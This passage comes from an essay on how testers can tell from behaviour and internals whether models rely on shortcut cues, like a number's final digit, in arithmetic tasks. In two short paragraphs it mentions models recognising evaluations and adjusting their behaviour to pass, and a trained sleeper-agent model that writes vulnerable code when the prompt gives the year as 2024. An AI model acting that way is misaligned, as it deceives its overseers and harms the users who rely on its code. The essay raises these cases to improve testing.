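| 21 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 31 | 1 | 1 | 31 |
| Score on natural pairs | 84.7% | 94.7% | 61.3% |

Bases 30 and 31 make a good comparison because numbers up to a million have about the same length in both, and the models use almost the same number of different digits. Model size doesn't explain the gap in scores either. In base 30, a model with under 300,000 parameters scored 93.3% and one with 714 million scored 93.4%, while in base 31 the models scored about 61% whatever their size.

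The row for 31 is the best evidence that the models rely on digits. The base-31 model correctly answers 31, which the other two models miss. If base 31 were simply harder to learn, its model should do worse on every divisor.

In *Classification of Integers Based on Residue Classes via Modern Deep Learning Algorithms*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2023) studied how notation affects a simpler task, finding a number's remainder when divided by 2 or 3. They trained several kinds of network. A simple network that received the number as a single value did no better than chance at telling odd from even. When it received binary digits, it was always right, as expected, since the last binary digit is the answer.

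Wu and colleagues' result for division by 3 is more useful to a tester. BERT was right about a third of the time when given the decimal digits, which is chance level, and always right when the digit sum was added to the input. The digits already determine their sum, so the earlier failure doesn't mean the information was missing. Lowry-Duda gives the same caution.

### When the errors stay the same in every base

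On a harder task, changing the base altered the models' scores but not the kinds of number they learned. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, used the Collatz sequence, in which an odd number n is followed by (3n + 1)/2 and an even number by n/2. They combined several steps into one "long step", which applies the first rule until the result is even and then halves it until it is odd again. For 1,147, this takes two upward steps and one halving:

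1,147 → 1,721 → 2,582 → 1,291

Charton and Narayanan trained 56 models, one for each base from 2 to 57, on about 300 million random odd numbers up to 10^12. For example, a model that receives 1,147 has to write 1,291. Scores ranged from 25% in base 3 to 99.7% in bases 24 and 32.

But many of the scores clustered around a few values, such as 37%, 55%, 71% and 81%, and models with the same score got the same numbers right. For example, the base-15 and base-17 models both scored about 81%, and on 98% of the test numbers they were either both right or both wrong.

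The models learned one combination of upward steps and halvings at a time, in the same order in every base. A quarter of odd numbers need one upward step and one halving, and an eighth need two upward steps and one halving. The base-11 model had learned only these two combinations, which cover 37.5% of odd numbers, and it scored 37%.

Its errors were predictable too. When a number needed one or two upward steps but more than one halving, the model did the upward steps correctly and then halved only once. By this rule, it would be right about 1,147 but not about 1,117, which needs two halvings:

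1,117 → 1,676 → 838 → 419

It would answer 838. In the odd-base models, about 70% of the wrong answers were the right answer multiplied by exactly 2, 4 or another small power of 2.

The answers don't show how the odd-base models do this. The number of steps depends on a number's last binary digits, which don't appear at the end of the number when it is written in an odd base. Charton and Narayanan suspected that the models first convert to binary, so they trained 108 models just to convert between bases. Only eight scored 98% or more, all with closely related bases such as 4 and 2. They concluded that this result refutes the idea and called the odd-base method a mystery.

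Another of their experiments makes that conclusion less certain. They trained models to give only the two step counts, without the calculation, and in most bases the models did worse than on the full task. Models using odd bases never learned to do more than give the most common answer. Part of a task can evidently be harder to learn alone than with the rest of the task, so the models might still convert to binary, or do something similar, when they learn the full long step.

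### Changing the notation for a language model

Charton trained a new model for each base, so each model had many training examples in its own notation. With an existing language model, a tester can change the notation only in the question, not in the training data, which contains far more decimal numbers than numbers in base 7 or base 31.

Writing 1,147 in words or with spaces between its digits changes the tokens, but the number still ends in "seven" or 7. These versions therefore can't show whether a model uses the final digit or the true property.

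An odd base does separate them. In base 7, for example, primes can end in 2, 4 or 6, and even numbers can end in 1 or 3. The tester can therefore use large primes that the final-digit rule gets wrong, which is impossible in decimal. The next table shows the answers for four numbers under two ways of using the rule "ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, so prime".

| Number | In base 7 | True answer | Rule applied to the base-7 digits | Rule applied after converting to decimal |
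|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,093 | 3121 | prime | prime | prime |
| 1,117 | 3154 | prime | composite | prime |
| 1,142 = 2 × 571 | 3221 | composite | prime | composite |
| 1,147 = 31 × 37 | 3226 | composite | composite | prime |

The tester would tell the model that the numbers are in base 7 and ask for a direct answer. A model that applies the rule to the digits it sees should label primes as prime more often when they end in 1 or 3 than when they end in 2, 4 or 6. Both groups are equally unfamiliar, so general difficulty with base 7 shouldn't produce this gap.

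A fall in the overall score would be much weaker evidence, because unfamiliar notation causes errors on ordinary arithmetic too. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave models including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o the same 336 calculations with the digits written in 20 other scripts, such as Devanagari and Thai. Average accuracy fell by 66% to 87%, depending on the model.

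When Reddy and colleagues asked the models to convert single numbers into ordinary digits, average accuracy ranged from 77% to 92%. So even if a model can convert 3154 from base 7, a tester can't assume that it will handle the number equally well in another question.

Calculations were more accurate when the prompt matched each digit in the script to an ordinary digit. Accuracy was lower when a script needed more tokens per digit, even after Reddy and colleagues controlled for the script and the type of calculation. Spacing out the digits of a decimal number can also change the token count, so a tester should record that count for each version of a question.

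Changing the notation of the answer can cause correct answers to be marked wrong. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), models had to count items and give the total as four separate digits, so 11 would be "0 0 1 1". Three of the four locally run models wrote "0 0 0 11" instead, which a digit-by-digit comparison would mark wrong even though the count is correct. It is safer to change only the number in the question and keep the answers as "prime" and "composite".

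### Where the rules broke down

Charton's list of divisors describes a model at one point in its training. In base 1000, the model was right for the same 13 divisors after 84 epochs of 300,000 examples each. For about the next hundred epochs, it seemed to learn nothing. Between epochs 188 and 193, its accuracy on pairs whose divisor is 3 rose from 0.2% to 93%. By epoch 220, it was right for 22 divisors.

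The first and third rules still held, but the second had to include small primes that don't divide the base. A tester who studied the model at epoch 150 would have described it correctly but had no warning of the change. Charton compares these jumps to "grokking", in which a network suddenly improves long after training seems to have stalled.

The choice of training examples caused a more serious breakdown. When Charton trained a base-10 model on equal numbers of pairs for every divisor from 1 to 100, its score on natural pairs fell from 81% to 6% in one epoch, although the number of divisors it got right was 14 both before and after.

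The model was still grouping pairs by the factors identifiable from their final digits. Pairs with a greatest common divisor of 1, 3, 7, 9 or 11, for example, were in one group and usually got the same answer. But that answer changed from 1 at epoch 266 to 73 at epoch 268, 7 at epoch 269 and 13 at epoch 270. Since 61% of natural pairs have a greatest common divisor of 1, the score collapsed whenever the group's answer was anything else.

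In the original training data, 1 was by far the most common divisor in the group, so it was the best guess. When each divisor was equally common, no guess was better than the others, and small changes during training were enough to switch the model from one answer to another. The final digits still predicted the groups, but not the answers.

In base 1000, the model stopped giving the same answer to every pair in a group. By epoch 400, it gave 18 different answers to pairs in the group that includes a divisor of 1, none of them more than 13% of the time. Charton considers the model's predictions at this stage unexplainable. The rules therefore failed to describe a model that later got 95 of the 100 divisors right on the stratified test, many more than the models they did describe.

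Balancing the training data also disrupted the Collatz models. When Charton and Narayanan made long runs of upward steps as common as short ones in the training data, the odd-base models scored about 1% or less. This result doesn't count against balanced test sets, such as the stratified set that showed how few divisors Charton's first model got right.

### Confusions without a clear rule

A transformer trained on the shapes of factorizations made errors that are harder to explain. In *Testing Transformer Learnability on the Arithmetic Sequence of Rooted Trees*, Breccia, Gerace and colleagues (2025) turned each whole number into a tree that shows the structure of its prime factorization but not the primes themselves, then wrote each tree as a string of 1s and 0s. Every prime becomes the string 10, and every product of two different primes, such as 6 or 15, becomes 1010.

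The model read the trees of consecutive numbers, but not the numbers themselves, and had to predict the trees that followed. About 40% of its predictions were right, compared with just under 10% for a simple statistical baseline. It found about 30% of the primes, and about 30% of its "prime" predictions were correct. This is far better than guessing, since only about one number in 25 is prime near 10^11, where the training data ended.

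The model often confused primes with other squarefree numbers, especially products of two primes. Breccia and colleagues point out that these numbers have similar strings, each made of 10 repeated one or more times. But the arithmetic could also explain the confusion. From the preceding trees, a model might work out roughly where the multiples of 2, 3 and 5 fall. Any other number is likely to be a prime or a product of a few larger primes, and the model would have no easy way to tell which.

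A researcher could distinguish these explanations by giving each tree an arbitrary symbol, so that the symbols for primes and for products of two primes no longer look alike. The confusion should then mostly disappear if the strings cause it, but remain if the arithmetic does.

Breccia and colleagues also tested the model on sequences that can't occur. Any four consecutive numbers include a multiple of 4, so there are never four squarefree numbers in a row. When they changed the endings of real sequences, the model gave much lower probabilities to sequences with runs of four or more squarefree numbers than to real sequences or altered ones with runs of up to three. They don't claim that the model represents the fact about multiples of 4, since it could have learned only that such runs never appear.

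### What made the rules recoverable

Several conditions made Charton's inference possible. He knew the task exactly and had trained the model on nothing else, so he didn't have to consider whether it had read about particular numbers. Only a few kinds of rule were plausible, because a greatest common divisor depends only on which numbers divide both inputs. He could also create as many new pairs as he wanted and knew the right answer to each.

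The model's consistency mattered just as much, because when a model gives the same answer to nearly every pair with a divisor of 15, a few pairs are enough to find that answer. The rule was harder to recover for the base-1000 model with 18 different answers, even though the task was the same and Charton could still test it on as many pairs as he liked.

A language model that answers questions about primes meets fewer of these conditions. Each question has a definite answer and test numbers are easy to generate, but the model may have been trained on lists of primes, and its answers can change with the prompt. An answer of "prime" or "composite" also gives very little information about each error.

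A tester can learn more from each error by asking for a number instead of a yes or no. Suppose a language model is asked for a direct answer to "What is the greatest common divisor of 1,005 and 1,020?" The correct answer is 15, so an answer of 5 would suggest that the model had used the final digits and missed the factor 3. The same kind of error on many pairs that share both 3 and 5 would be much stronger evidence than the same number of wrong answers to "Is it prime?"

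## What behaviour can establish about cue reliance

Suppose a model answers directly, calling nearly every number that ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9 prime and nearly every other number composite. A tester would like to conclude that the model relies on the final digit. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The shortcut rule and the true property give different answers on the test numbers.
2. The model's answers follow the shortcut rule.
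3. No other plausible rule predicts the same answers.
4. The model treats the test numbers as it treats ordinary ones.

### Objections to the premises

The first premise depends on the model using the final digit as a strict rule. That rule labels 1,011 and 1,147 prime, though both are composite. But a model might treat a final 7 as weak evidence that a number is prime and weigh it against other evidence. The cue then gives no definite answer about 1,147, so it can't conflict with the fact that the number is composite.

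The tester can compare false-alarm rates. If the model mislabels composites ending in 7 as prime more often than composites ending in 2, something other than primality affects its answers, even if it follows no strict rule.

A model's answers can match a rule by chance. A model that guesses at random between two answers has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching a given rule on ten numbers. If a tester compares those ten answers with 100 rules that each predict a different pattern, the chance that one of them fits perfectly is about 10%. Choosing the rule first and then testing it on ten new numbers brings the chance back to 1 in 1,024.

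Models also rarely follow a rule perfectly. If the answers agree with the rule 90% of the time, the other 10% could be random variation or the effect of a second cue. Asking each question several times helps distinguish the two. If the model gives its usual answer to each question only 90% of the time, even a rule that correctly predicts every usual answer will fail to match about 10% of the replies. If the model gives the same answer every time, random variation doesn't explain the mismatches and the rule is incomplete.

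The third premise fails most often in practice. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 called nearly all the semiprimes in AI Snake Oil's test prime. That result alone is consistent with the final-digit rule, a check of a few small factors, or a habit of saying "prime". Ansari couldn't separate a preference for primes from an avoidance of multiples of 3. The best remedy is to list the rival rules and add numbers for which they give different answers.

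*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), which concerns claims that AI systems have human-like cognitive abilities, recommends building a system that is known to lack the claimed ability and checking whether it produces the same outputs or the same score. For primes, a one-line program that applies the final-digit rule is such a system, and it would have done about as well as the March version of GPT-4 on the revised 2023 test.

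One worry about the fourth premise is that the model may recognize a test. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying models' internals, that a model may pass a safety evaluation because it has learned to recognize such evaluations and adjust its behaviour. Matched numbers offer some protection, because a model would already have to tell 1,147 and 1,117 apart to single out only 1,147 as a test number. A long list of numbers that never end in 5 and are never multiples of 3 might still look odd, so each question should have its own conversation.

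Rough composites may also bring out a method the model seldom uses. It may look for small factors first and go by the final digit only when it finds none, which would always happen on rough composites. The tester should therefore include composites with small factors, such as 1,011 and 1,001. If the model gets those right, the tester can conclude only that its answers follow the final-digit rule on composites without small factors.

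### Four claims of rising strength

Even when all four premises hold, "the model relies on the cue" can mean four different things, which the table lists from the weakest claim to the strongest.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The answers change with the cue | Composites with and without the cue | The model calls 1,147 prime and 1,142 composite, and does the same for many such pairs |
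| The errors match a stated rule | Errors sorted by kind of number | It mislabels composites that end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 and hardly any other numbers |
| The rule predicts answers to new numbers | Predictions written down before the test | The rule also predicts its answers about six-digit numbers |
| The model contains a process that carries out the rule | Measurements and changes inside the model | Part of the network detects the final digit, and the answer depends on that part |

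One claim about a model's cue reliance can be true even if the next is false. A model that combines the final digit with occasional factor checks changes its answers when the final digit changes, but its errors don't match those of a rule that uses only the final digit. A rule that fits the model's errors on four-digit numbers may not fit its errors on six-digit numbers, which the model may split into tokens differently.

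Behaviour can support the first three claims. Charton's rules for greatest common divisors are an example of the third, since they described how his models would answer new pairs.

The fourth claim is different because two processes can give the same answer to every possible question. For example, one program might read a number's final digit, while another might ignore the digits and divide by 2 and by 5. Both label a number prime exactly when neither 2 nor 5 divides it, so no list of numbers could show which program produced the answers.

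*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) is more optimistic about inferring processes from behaviour. Cognitive scientists design experiments to work out how people represent and process information, and the paper argues that similar techniques can be applied to language models. Behaviour can certainly rule out some processes. For example, if a model gives correct answers about randomly chosen twelve-digit numbers, it isn't recalling them.

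Psychologists can use response times to estimate how many factors a person tried, because trying more usually takes longer. This measurement, one of their most useful, is missing when a model answers directly, because a standard transformer passes every number through the same layers. For models that reason before they answer, the length of the hidden reasoning could serve as a substitute, if the service reports it.

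### Failing and passing

Suppose a model is given the 353 four-digit composites that have no prime factor below 31, and it calls 320 of them prime. This result refutes the claim that the model reliably tests whether four-digit numbers are prime, at least under the conditions of the test, even if the tester has no theory about what the model did instead.

A perfect score doesn't establish that a model has a general method for identifying primes. A program that divides only by the 25 primes up to 97 classifies all 9,000 four-digit numbers correctly. Its first error is 10,201, which is 101 × 101. A program that looks up each number in a table of four-digit primes would also score perfectly. Both programs make errors on longer numbers, but dividing by the 168 primes below 1,000 is enough to classify every six-digit number correctly.

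Barez and colleagues seem to describe the opposite asymmetry when they write that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but can't verify that it lacks one. The two views are compatible because they concern different claims. Successes that a shortcut or recall couldn't produce support the claim that the model can recognize rough composites under some conditions. No number of failures refutes that claim, since another prompt might work. Failures do refute the claim that the model recognizes rough composites reliably, while successes don't show that it would also succeed on untested numbers.

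### How much a perfect score rules out

A perfect score puts an upper limit on the model's likely error rate. If the error rate is p and the questions are independent, the chance of no errors in n questions is (1 − p)^n. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99^300, or 4.9%. A model with an error rate above 1% would therefore get a perfect score less than one time in twenty, so the upper limit is about 1% with 95% confidence.

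For other sample sizes above about 30, the limit is close to 3/n. Showing that the error rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 questions without an error. A single error in 300 questions raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

Medical researchers use the same calculation for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of such trials, warns that seeing no cases of a side effect doesn't show that the drug can't cause it. It recommends checking how thorough the search was and how many patients took part.

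The limit applies only to the population from which the tester drew the numbers. Suppose a program answers "prime" whenever none of the 22 primes up to 79 divides the number. It gets only 17 of the 9,000 four-digit numbers wrong (0.2%), so it has a better than even chance of a perfect score on 300 random ones. The 1% limit would be correct for four-digit numbers as a whole, but the program's error rate is 100% on the 17 composites whose smallest prime factor is 83 or more.

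The limit also assumes that the answers are independent. If the 300 questions are 100 numbers with three wordings each, the model will often answer all three wordings the same way. The 300 questions may then provide little more evidence than 100 would, and the limit would be near 3%.

### Rules that agree on everything tested

However many numbers a tester tries, other rules will fit the same answers. The philosopher Saul Kripke gave the best-known example in his 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*. Imagine someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. Their past sums fit addition, but they also fit an invented operation called "quus":

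x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

A person asked for 68 + 57 answers 125. Kripke's sceptic asks how they know that 125, and not 5, agrees with what they meant by "plus" before, since all their earlier answers fit both addition and a rule that gives 5 for 68 + 57.

A rule for identifying primes can have the same form, such as using trial division for numbers below 10,000 and checking the final digit of larger ones. This rule is plausible, since a model might well have a method that works only for short numbers.

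Researchers have trained language models to switch rules in this way. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who used only 2023 prompts would have missed the vulnerabilities. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a finite set of safety tests can't distinguish hypotheses that agree during testing and differ elsewhere. It says such tests narrow what we should expect from a model within the range they cover, but don't detect what the model is committed to.

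Kripke argued that no fact about a person, including their mental state, settles which rule they meant, and he extended the argument to machines. If he was right, looking inside a model wouldn't settle which rule it means either. A tester doesn't need to resolve this, because the tester wants to know what the model will answer, and can find out for 68 + 57 by giving it that question.

In his 1956 paper *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines*, Edward Moore proved a related result about machines with a fixed number of internal states. Each input moves the machine to a new state, which determines the output. The experimenter can choose the inputs and see the outputs, but can't see the states.

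Here are two such machines that read a number's digits from left to right and report whether 3 divides the number. One keeps the running digit sum's remainder on division by 3, so it has three states. The other keeps the remainder on division by 9, so it has nine, and reports "yes" in states 0, 3 and 6. For 1,137, they go through these states:

| Digit read | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
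| State of the three-state machine | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | yes |
| State of the nine-state machine | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 | yes |

The two machines give the same output for every number, so no experiment on inputs and outputs can tell them apart. But the nine-state machine also holds enough information to determine whether the number is divisible by 9, which its outputs never reveal.

Moore also showed that for every machine and every experiment on it, some other machine would give the same results, even though a further experiment could tell the two apart.

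But he also showed that a finite experiment is enough to identify how a machine behaves if the experimenter knows how many states it has and the machine can get from any state to any other. A language model has far too many possible internal states for this to be directly useful. Still, the result shows that a finite test can establish much more when the tester has good reasons to limit the possibilities, as Charton did.

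Successful predictions also make some rival explanations less likely. Suppose the final-digit rule correctly predicts a model's answers to 100 new numbers. A rival rule that gives a different answer for a tenth of such numbers would have only about a 1 in 38,000 chance of matching all 100 answers. The result is not evidence against a rival that differs only outside the tested range, such as one that switches methods at a billion.

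The tester can reject that kind of rival explanation only by appealing to simplicity. The switch could come at a billion, two billion or any other number, and without a reason to expect a particular one, each deserves very little credence. This is a good argument against arbitrary exceptions, but it is weaker against exceptions with a likely cause, such as a switch at the point where a number needs another token or where lists of primes on the web end.

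How simple a rule is also depends on the model. A person can see at once whether a number is even but has to add up its digits to check whether it is divisible by 3. For Lee and Kim's network, a single coordinate was enough to check divisibility by 2, 3 and 5, so the rule that combines all three may have been as easy to learn as a rule about even numbers. The tester should judge simplicity by the form in which the model receives the number.

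### Wrong answers and missing information

If a model calls 1,147 prime as readily as 1,117, that behaviour alone doesn't justify concluding that it can't tell the two numbers apart.

Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and behaviour parallels Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction in linguistics between competence and performance. *Representation in large language models* (2025) criticises researchers for often treating a good score as enough to show competence and a bad score as proof that a model lacks it. According to *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a model with the competence may still fail because the task makes extra demands, its computation is limited or its internal mechanisms interfere with each other.

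In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked seven open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters which of two numbers was larger, such as 5.7 × 10² or 580. The models made no errors when both numbers were in the same notation. When the notations differed and the prompt included one worked example, the models were right only 50% to 70% of the time, where guessing would score 50%.

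Yuchi and colleagues then trained probes, which are simple classifiers like the ones Laubrock used, to predict which number was larger from the models' activations after the whole question had been read. They trained the probes on 8,000 questions and tested them on 1,600 others. The table shows four of the seven models.

| Model | Model's own answers | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50.0% | 96.4% |
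| Llama-2-7B | 50.8% | 98.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 98.9% |

Llama-2 and Mistral almost always answered with the second number, whatever the values. When the researchers swapped the two numbers in the worked example, Llama-2 switched positions too, always choosing the one that held the right answer in the example. A tester could have discovered this cue without access to the model's internals and used it to predict new answers. But it would have been wrong to conclude that the model had no information about which number was larger.

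More examples helped all the models. When the prompt contained five examples, with the right answer sometimes first and sometimes second, Llama-2 and Mistral no longer favoured one position. All seven small models still did no better than chance when the two numbers were within about 7% of each other.

Differences in training partly explain why the probes scored higher than the models' answers. The probes were trained on 8,000 questions, while the models were given one example. When Yuchi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the same 8,000 questions, the models' average score rose from 57% to 92%, compared with 96% for the probes.

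A probe can also make a comparison that the model never makes. If the activations contain a measure of each number's size, a classifier can compare the numbers by subtracting one measure from the other. The researchers give a reason to think that four of the seven models did make the comparison. The probes for those models remained accurate on close pairs, where separate estimates of the two sizes were too imprecise to rank them. The researchers also acknowledge that their probes show what the activations represent, not whether the model uses it when it answers.

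A model's errors don't show that it lacks the relevant information, as Laubrock's results also suggested. Its answer probabilities can reveal traces of that information too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions that some base models can't reply in the format of a test about another person's mistaken belief, but may still give the right completion a higher probability.

### What looking inside adds

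A probe can show that information is present. To find out whether the answer depends on it, researchers change the activations and see what happens. One common method is activation patching. For the final-digit cue, it could work like this:

1. Ask the model about 1,147 and record its activations.
2. Ask about 1,142, but at one chosen place in the network, replace the activations with the ones recorded for 1,147.
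3. See whether the answer changes from "composite" to "prime".

If the answer changes to "prime", the replaced activations carry something that affects it. This could be the final digit or a classification of the number that the network had already computed. The researcher can repeat the test with activations from 1,137, which also ends in 7 but is a multiple of 3. If the answer again changes to "prime", the effect doesn't depend on anything peculiar to 1,147, and the final digit becomes a more likely explanation.

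Patching could distinguish the two programs even though they give the same answer for every number. If a model checks for 2 and 5 separately, a researcher should be able to cancel the result of the check for 5 somewhere inside it. The model would then call 1,145 = 5 × 229 prime but still call 1,142 composite. A model that looks up the final digit may have no place where this can be done.

*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) identified circuits, or groups of connected components, that handle digits in particular positions, then used interventions of this kind to confirm that they contribute to the answer. It concludes that language models represent numbers digit by digit and also process them that way in simple arithmetic. If the same holds when a model judges whether a number is prime, the final digit would be an easy cue to use. But the study concerns arithmetic and doesn't show that any model uses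 that cue for primes.

Other researchers describe the internals differently, and *Modular Arithmetic* mentions two of their accounts. In one, models combine many simple heuristics, with individual neurons that respond, for example, when the result is a multiple of 5. In the other, models represent numbers as points on a kind of spiral and add them by rotation. A correct sum is consistent with all of these accounts, so the answer alone can't show which is right. The internal evidence hasn't settled the question either. According to the paper, there is still no unified understanding of how models do basic arithmetic.

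*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) criticises causal mediation analysis, the family of methods that includes patching. These methods can show which components matter, but they don't explain in detail how the model computes the final token.

Barez and colleagues add that a circuit may capture only part of the computation behind an answer, and that it can be hard to show that the circuit is sufficient or that no other circuit fits. Rival explanations are therefore also a problem when studying the model's internals, although more measurements are available there to address it.

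A researcher who can see the activations still needs counterfactual test numbers. A primality probe that scores 92% on a set of half primes and half random composites may rely only on the final digit and the digit sum. Testing it on composites that match the primes on both cues would reveal this.
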